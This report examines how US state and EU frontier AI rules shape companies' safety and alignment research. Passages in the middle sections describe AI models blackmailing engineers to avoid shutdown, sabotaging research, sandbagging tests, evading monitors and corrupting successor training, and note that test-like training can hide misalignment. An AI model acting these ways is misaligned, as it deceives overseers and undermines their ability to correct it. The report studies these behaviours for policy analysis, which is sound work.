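# How regulation aimed at a few AI companies affects their alignment research

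## Which AI companies do the rules single out, and what must they do?

Frontier AI regulation is law that applies to the few companies training the most powerful AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted such rules since 2024, and the US federal government has a voluntary arrangement. The same companies do much of the research on whether these models are safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and pointed out that the public relies on them to learn what the newest systems can do and how they might go wrong. A law that changes what these firms choose to study or publish therefore changes what everyone else knows about these systems.

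Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. For example, a researcher might train a model to conceal a goal, then check whether a colleague's method can uncover it. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. One evaluation might measure whether a model can talk a novice through a step in making a pathogen, and another might test whether it disables its monitoring software when given the chance. A safety framework is a published document describing how a company assesses and limits severe risks. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but several laws now require them. A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing its tests, behaviour and safeguards.

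### Thresholds in place of names

The three state laws apply to any company that meets a numerical test, and none of them mentions OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the earliest, and New York and Illinois copied its test almost word for word. The test starts with computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need 116 days to do that much arithmetic.

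The count includes later training as well as the original run. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Neither amount exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a "frontier developer". A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run in which it intends to use that much computing.

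A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or firm that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. If the company in the example earned only $90 million last year but belongs to a group that took in $3 billion, it is a large frontier developer. The law does not cover a retailer with $50 billion in sales and an in-house model of 10^25 operations, because the model is too small to make the retailer a frontier developer.

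A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenues of $100 million falls in the law's lower tier. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The law does little to enforce these duties, because its main enforcement clause imposes civil penalties only on large frontier developers.

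New York and Illinois also set up registers that identify the companies by name. The rule codified in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from January 1, 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's business names, addresses, major owners and a contact person, and the company must renew it every two years. Each registered company pays a share of the regulator's costs. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets up a similar register from the same date, with yearly renewal.

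*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives the European threshold as 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, with no revenue condition. The European AI Office, the European Commission's body for these rules, can grant a waiver. Article 52 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also directs the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing "systemic risk", whereas the American registers list companies.

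### Models, uses and companies

Legislators regulating frontier AI have to choose a trigger, the condition that brings someone under the rule. The trigger can be a property of a model, such as the computation used to train it, a use, such as screening job applicants, or a feature of the company, such as its size or spending. Regulation triggered by features of the company is usually called entity-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House science office.

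Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a poor measure of how dangerous it is. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the computing time it used before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold. Training operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, a failed run that engineers restart from a saved copy, or the computing an older, covered model used for research that led to a new model's design. Each question has several defensible answers, and a company near the threshold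 has reason to prefer the ones that keep its model below it.

Rules about single models do not cover dangers that arise from how a company operates or combines its models. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its internal systems. It may also combine two models that are fairly harmless alone into a dangerous system. Making dangerous behaviour the trigger for regulation would not help, because companies would then have an incentive not to look for it.

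Rules triggered by how a model is used also fail because they apply to the businesses that license the model, which can't detect or fix deception it learned in training. Such rules also cover a wide range of businesses. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would be "deciding" who saw the ad.

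Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any firm that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Corporate spending changes more slowly than model design, and a generalist legislator can follow it. A high threshold exempts start-ups and lets a regulator reserve its scarce expertise for the firms where it is most needed. They cite finance as a precedent, where a product's risk depends on the continuing conduct of the firm behind it and large institutions already face rules that small ones do not. They contrast this with medicines, because a deployed AI system can become more dangerous through something its developer does later, while a pill that has left the factory usually does not.

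Ball and Ramakrishnan are most troubled by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread. If a firm well behind the frontier can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a rule limited to the biggest spenders would not cover that firm. They reply that the leading firms would still pose risks of their own and still need watching. That seems right, but it doesn't address the risk from other firms, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. California's legislators also accept, in their findings in SB 53, that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less that companies will split themselves up to stay under a spending limit, because courts have long experience with such manoeuvres and the firms concerned are few and conspicuous.

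These arguments rest on reasoning about design, with support from other industries. No one has yet compared how AI companies behave under the different triggers. The state laws also combine the two types of trigger. A company owes the full set of duties only if it meets both a computing test, which is a model trigger, and a revenue test, which is a company trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected such mixtures to keep some of the faults of a model trigger. Because the laws test revenue rather than spending, a well-funded laboratory that trains enormous models but sells nothing would escape the upper tier in all three states, even though it would meet the $1 billion spending test. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions, with a preference for tests that outsiders can verify.

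### The duties side by side

The table lists what the largest developers must do. The New York column is based on the final bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), better known as the RAISE Act. The Illinois penalties come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column is based on Kodama and Chen, except that the framework entry comes from the first commitment in the EU's Code of Practice and the fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act as adopted.

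| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Register January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Code August 2025; enforcement scheduled for August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same, with more detail | Same as California | Code signatories adopt one |
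| Evaluations | Company sets its own tests and publishes summaries with each new model | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Code sets standards for evaluators' access, time and resources |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
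| Outside scrutiny | Framework must describe the use of third parties | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit | External evaluators for new models, with an exception for similarly safe ones |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
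| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |

The American laws all target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Alignment research is most directly relevant to the last of these. The European code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

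The framework is the main requirement in the three states. In it, the company must describe how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, protects its model files and handles risks from its own internal use of a model. The statutes list these topics but leave the content to the company. A large developer that departs from its own published framework is liable to a penalty. New York requires slightly more than California. Its law calls for a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each topic, while California's calls for a description of how the company "approaches" it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for AEI, defends the laws' general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

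Europe prescribes more. Under the Code, evaluators should have deep access to a model, including its internal activations and a version with minimal safeguards where one exists and security allows. They should have at least twenty business days to test the model before release. Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, and Meta has declined. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. On that schedule, the duties have been enforceable for four months, less time than they have existed as commitments.

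The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the deadlines do. In the American laws a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

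Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the clause on weights would not require the company to report the theft to the American states, but a signatory to the European code would have to report it within five days.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. It sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and explains any material departure from the rules. But the audit covers compliance, so an auditor could report that a company had followed its framework faithfully without judging whether the framework or the model was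 any good.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less for larger ones. Under the European formula, a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. If the American laws change what companies do, the fines are probably not the main reason. Publicity or the legal risk of making a false statement seem more plausible, though this is a guess based on the size of the fines.

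### Who gets to read the reports

The public can read a company's framework, its system cards and, once the Illinois audits begin, a redacted audit report. The company may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

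Companies send the state critical safety incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of risk from internal use. All three states exempt these documents from public records law, so journalists and academics have no right to receive them. In New York, the exemption still applies when the office passes a report to another agency. California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public instead gets an annual digest with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

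Companies use their newest models internally first, often months before customers get them, and send assessments of that use to an office that must keep them confidential. This makes it much harder to measure how these laws affect safety research. Outsiders can count published evaluations and compare system cards over time, but they can't tell whether a company has begun to study something new and told only the regulator.

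New York chose an unusual regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's signature to March 27, 2026 and describes the office's power to make rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, so the New York duties could grow without another vote of the legislature. California's reports go to an emergency services agency with a much narrower power to make rules.

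SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among the staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, many of whom do the safety evaluations. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

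### The federal arrangement

The US federal government has taken a looser approach. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), published on June 6, describes an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies early access to the AI systems with the strongest cyber capabilities. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

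The order left the details to a later framework. A few days before the framework was due, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unclear: how the review would run, which models would count as frontier models, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On August 3, an official told reporters that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had also declined to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

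The White House plan for vetting AI models is secret, but some of its contents reached the press. Officials met the large technology companies on August 4. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the document, that most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition from left and right wanted it published. A company that knows what government reviewers look for can prepare for it, and may well shift some of its testing to match. While the criteria stay secret, outsiders could not trace such a shift to the review.

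All three states let a developer meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the state has designated that standard and it is at least substantially equivalent. In Illinois, there must also be an equivalent federal audit requirement. A voluntary federal framework that the public cannot read is a poor candidate to replace the state rules, so for now a company that takes part in the federal review must still meet all its state obligations.

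## What safety research do the rules require, and what do they leave to choice?

Europe's rules require much more research than the American ones, which let companies choose their own tests and danger thresholds. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is forty pages long, and many of those pages describe experiments that companies have to design, run and write up.

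### Tests for four risks

A company that signs the Code must evaluate its models for four risks: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code gives examples of suitable methods, and the company picks among them. In a human uplift study, researchers give a model to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. Researchers can also build a "model organism", a model they train to have a bad trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it.

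When assessing the risk of loss of control, a company has to consider whether a model can tell when it is being tested, can evade human oversight, resists changes to its goals, or colludes with other models. A standard question-and-answer test won't settle any of these.

The methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice, so the duty grows as the field advances. If someone develops a much better test that undermines a company's earlier case that its model was acceptable, the company must update its report on the model. Enforcing this standard takes a regulator who follows the research closely. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of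 tracking developments at the frontier, and they recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 staff.

The most demanding clause concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may score badly because it lacks an ability, because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). The Code requires the company to minimise the chance that weak testing or sandbagging explains a low score, and to give the model as much help as a plausible attacker could. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this clause with the work that eight developers had reported. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests, and weapons tests that allowed five attempts at a question.

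Giving a model more attempts and room for longer answers doesn't solve sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company that signed the Code therefore has to investigate whether its model underperformed on purpose. This may be the clearest case of a legal rule that requires companies to do alignment research.

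Companies must also attack their own safeguards, for instance by using prompts that get around a model's refusals or by retraining it not to refuse. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these attacks must be. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing time for repeat runs, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

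### Internal use and documentation

Companies also have to study the risks of using their own models internally. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025), these include the possibility that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies use models to write research code and generate training data, so a misaligned model could manipulate safety research or corrupt the training of its successor.

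But Charnock and colleagues also point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a company should disclose about such use. They propose a list of questions. A company could answer some from its records, such as how long models work without a person steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Others need experiments, such as trying to make a model consistently fool its monitors or measuring how often it recognises that it is being evaluated. A company can leave these experiments out of the assessment it summarises for California unless its own framework promises them.

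The European rules require more paperwork. For each model, the company must send the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the model's risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. Much of this is clerical, but the company must also do three things that take research to do well: explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, name the conditions under which that explanation would fail, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

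### Alignment work that no rule demands

The table compares the Code with SB 53 for several kinds of research. The lower rows cover work that many alignment researchers consider central.

| Research | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber tests | State-of-the-art tests | Company picks tests and thresholds |
| Manipulation tests | State-of-the-art tests | Outside the law's list of catastrophic risks |
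| Loss-of-control tests | State-of-the-art tests | Company picks tests and thresholds |
| Attacks on safeguards | A duty, scaled to how much the release decision relies on them | Framework must cover whether safeguards are adequate |
| Risk from internal use | Description of the use | Assessment under the framework, with regular summaries to the state |
| Safer training methods | Company picks suitable safeguards | Company picks suitable safeguards |
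| Interpretability | Access to model internals for evaluators, as appropriate; no duty to improve the methods | No duty |
| Theories of generalisation | Results must hold outside the test; no duty to explain why | No duty |
| Supervising models more capable than people | Evasion of oversight is a listed source of risk; no duty to develop methods | Framework must cover models that get round oversight; no duty to develop methods |

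Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. The Code supports it indirectly, because evaluators should get access to model internals. Its glossary also lists techniques that make a model more transparent as one way to show that a test is sound. A company must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect its safeguards, for instance if a new model's written reasoning is harder for people to follow. These provisions give a company some reason to use interpretability tools that already work, but don't require it to fund the basic research that might produce better ones.

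A theory of generalisation would explain why a model trained in some situations behaves as it does in others. The Code's closest requirement is "external validity", which means that test results must be a fair guide to behaviour outside the tests. A company can support this without such a theory, by testing in varied settings and documenting how those settings differ from the real world.

Methods for supervising systems more capable than people get even less support. A company might need them, for example, to check whether a model hid something when it wrote a million lines of code that no engineer can follow. The Code lists evasion of oversight as a source of risk, and its examples of emerging safeguards include defences against a model that undermines other safeguards. But most of its deadlines are short. The company must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months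 and judge whether its framework will suit the next twelve, so a project that might produce results in five years contributes little to either document.

The Code also gives more weight to a model's capabilities than to its tendencies, though alignment is mostly a matter of tendencies. For the four named risks, a company must define measurable risk levels in terms of capabilities and "may additionally" include tendencies. The duty to test for loss of control partly offsets this, since the Code includes misalignment in its description of that risk.

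In a more generous recital at the start of the Code, the companies recognise that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art in safety, and that a more efficient method with equal or better results deserves credit. A laboratory with an interpretability breakthrough could then use the new method to comply, but early work gets no such credit if nobody can yet demonstrate its value.

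### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. It is economists' standard account of what happens when a reward covers only part of a job. In the usual example, teachers paid according to test scores will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity.

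Suppose an employer can measure one of a worker's two tasks perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker does some of both even without a bonus. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is one half, the bonus should be 6. If the tasks are equally valuable and every hour spent on one is taken from the other, the bonus should be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can therefore explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output exist.

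A regulator doesn't pay AI researchers, but penalties and publicity can have a similar effect on the company that does. Suppose a laboratory divides 100 safety researchers between work that the rules measure, such as weapons tests, and work that they don't, such as theories of generalisation. Call the two numbers m and n. The laboratory maximises a√m + b√n, where a and b reflect how much it values each kind of work. The square roots mean that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. At the best split, moving one more person across would gain nothing, so a/(2√m) = b/(2√n), which gives

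m/n = (a/b)².

If a = b, the split is 50/50. If a new rule then doubles a, the ratio becomes four to one, or 80/20. Unmeasured work loses 30 of its 50 people, even though nobody at the laboratory values it any less.

If the staff also grows to 250, the same ratio puts 200 people on measured work and 50 on unmeasured work, so unmeasured work loses nobody. A staff of 150 would split into 120 and 30. A laboratory that could hire any number of researchers at a constant cost would choose a staff of exactly 250, because the best value of n would then depend only on b and the cost of a researcher. Crowding out therefore depends on whether the budget is fixed. Even without a budget limit, scarce talent could cause some crowding out. If competition for evaluators raised the cost of every researcher by 10%, the laboratory would keep about 41 people on unmeasured work instead of 50.

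The Code also indirectly supports some basic research. A better interpretability method might expose sandbagging, so a rule that rewards good sandbagging tests also makes interpretability more valuable. If b rises by half while a doubles, the original 100 people split 64/36 instead of 80/20. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

### Training on cases like the test

Even the work that gets measured can mislead, because a company can improve a score without improving much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Anthropic's own models. An earlier Anthropic study had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The 2026 paper used three such dilemmas, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet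 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and trained on those. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Next they told the model to reason more openly about its values while it wrote its responses, then removed those instructions before training on the results. This reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

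Training on test-like cases produced excellent test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A very different dataset contained conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the model itself never had a chance to blackmail anyone. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data achieved the same test result as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

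The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on cases that resembled tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

A company that needs a low score for a regulator could take the same shortcut, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The Code only partly protects against this. Its examples of sound testing include keeping test data out of training, but the Anthropic team trained on new cases that resembled the test, so a check for copied data would have found nothing. A more relevant clause requires companies to describe the limitations of their safeguards. The Code's example is training on bad behaviour in a way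 that makes later instances harder to identify, which is very close to what Kutasov and colleagues found ten months after the Commission published the Code.

Still, the experiment was not about regulation. The researchers chose the test themselves and published the gap they found, and no regulator's deadline depended on the score. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models from one company. A broader set of tests revealed the problem, so the experiment does not show that testing is useless. It suggests that a regulator learns more from tests that look nothing like a model's training.

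Engineers in older industries use the term "paper safety" for safety documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss this problem in connection with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They criticise AI researchers for writing safety cases mainly about finished models. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Their criticism is aimed at research on safety cases, but it also applies to any duty that a company can satisfy with tests just before release. To try to avoid this, the Code requires lighter tests throughout development.

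### Can legal duties protect safety teams?

The example of the 100 researchers depends on the laboratory having a stable safety budget to divide. A company racing its competitors might cut the whole budget, and a legal duty could make such a cut harder. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They write that independent oversight in those industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, but the AI companies had promised little of it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

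The Code requires management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can partly meet its duty to assign responsibilities by putting a senior executive with no role in research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. Kodama and Chen also list a duty to keep risk staff independent and to give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. A head of safety who needs more computing time can cite these provisions in a budget meeting. In California, they can cite the company's own binding framework.

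This argument seems good for measured work but weaker for unmeasured work. Suppose management cuts the 100 researchers to 60. Without any rule, and with a = b, the laboratory would keep 30 on each kind of work. If complying with the law takes at least 50 people, the laboratory will keep 50 on measured work and only 10 on unmeasured work. The duty helps everyone if it persuades management not to make the cut, but if the cut goes ahead, it falls mostly on unmeasured work. The Code's resource duty covers people with assigned responsibility for managing risk, and a team working on theories of generalisation may not qualify.

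Direct evidence is scarce on both sides. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and did not measure budgets.

### Companies wrote their frameworks first

Companies were already doing some of the work that might be credited to the laws. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies voluntarily adopted the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, though some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. So a company that publishes a weapons test in 2026 may be complying with a law while doing what it would have done anyway. Anthropic, for example, began its work on blackmail after finding the problem in its own assessment of Claude 4.

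Companies also influenced the rules more directly by commenting on several drafts of the European Code, alongside civil society groups and independent experts. For California's bill, a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The companies had less need to write that bill, because it enforces whatever they put in their frameworks.

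Companies still have that influence now that the rules are in place. SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The Code defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept, although its "state of the art" standard goes further. If every company neglects a subject, an industry consensus will probably omit it.

The frameworks have large gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the strongest commitment on each criterion would score 54%. On loss of control, most companies described open research directions where the reviewers wanted specific safeguards. A law that enforces such a framework may therefore require only that the company keep doing research, which is too vague a commitment to violate easily.

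A company that expects its promises to become enforceable also has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, though they did not attribute this to the prospect of regulation. California now requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which makes such changes more visible.

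Any effect of the law should be easiest to see in duties that go beyond what companies had already promised. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. It also requires measurable risk levels, while all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If these practices spread mainly among companies that signed the Code, it would be a plausible cause. More weapons tests would be much weaker evidence, because companies were already running them before the Code existed.

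### The secret federal criteria

Because the White House framework is unpublished, most researchers don't know what test result would worry a reviewer, how hard the reviewer would try to elicit it, or whether loss of control counts. Academics therefore can't design better tests for the framework's criteria or check whether a company's evaluations meet them. In the example of the 100 researchers, a rule changes the split by raising the value of measured work, but criteria that researchers have never read can't raise the value of their projects.

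Keeping a test secret can be useful, because a developer can't easily train a model on cases like those in a test it has never seen. But Stan reported that the big companies have read the document, so any tests it describes in detail would lose that advantage.

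## Has the safety research of the covered companies changed?

The large American AI developers published safety papers at a somewhat higher rate in early 2026 than in 2025, and three of them have revised their safety frameworks since SB 53 took effect. No study appears to isolate the effect of regulation on either change. The paper counts are small and stop in May 2026, and many other events in the same months could have led companies to do more safety research.

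### What companies studied before the laws

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. The period ends four months before the EU Code began and nine months before SB 53 took effect, so the figures can serve as a baseline.

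Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 255 safety papers and the universities 438. Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities'.

The language model put each safety paper into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, privacy and security, the safety of AI agents, ethics and bias, policy and governance, and risks after deployment. Companies concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release, and their output in both was accelerating. Universities focused much more on ethics and bias.

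Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The universities published just over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medical uses (53 against 9) and on misinformation (53 against 8). Only six company papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users.

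The division between pre-deployment and post-deployment research is rough. The model assigned each paper to one category using only its title and abstract, so it put some studies of flattering chatbots under alignment. When the researchers looked more closely at the testing papers, they estimated that 15% to 35% dealt substantively with deployed systems.

Even so, the baseline is useful because it shows that the companies' focus on tests before release was already strong and growing by early 2025. The new rules mostly reward such tests, so someone who began counting in 2026 might wrongly credit the rules for that focus. Strauss and colleagues attribute it to commercial incentives and to a school of thought that worries most about existential risk.

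There is some evidence that AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work from competitors. If the decline continued, a company could do more safety research because of a law and still publish less.

### Papers published since

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine companies, has the closest thing to a before-and-after count of safety research. It lists research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as work on interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities.

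| Papers on extreme risks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five American companies published 39 of these papers in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026. At that pace they would publish about 55 in 2026, roughly 40% more than in 2025. xAI contributed nothing to the increase, although it signed the EU Code.

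The increase could be chance. If papers appeared at random at the 2025 rate, a five-month period would have about 16 on average, and 23 or more about one time in fifteen. Papers also cluster around conference deadlines, which makes a count that high more likely than this estimate.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the list for his website AI Lab Watch, compiled the papers up to July 2025, and the institute's staff added the rest. If the staff searched more thoroughly or had a looser idea of what was relevant than he did, the count would rise even if the companies' research had not changed.

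The whole field has grown too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to measure the share of research on safety and ethics. At three of the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), the number of papers rose 86%, from 6,619 in 2023 to 12,319 in 2025. The American companies' papers on extreme risks rose 77% over the same two years, roughly keeping pace with the field.

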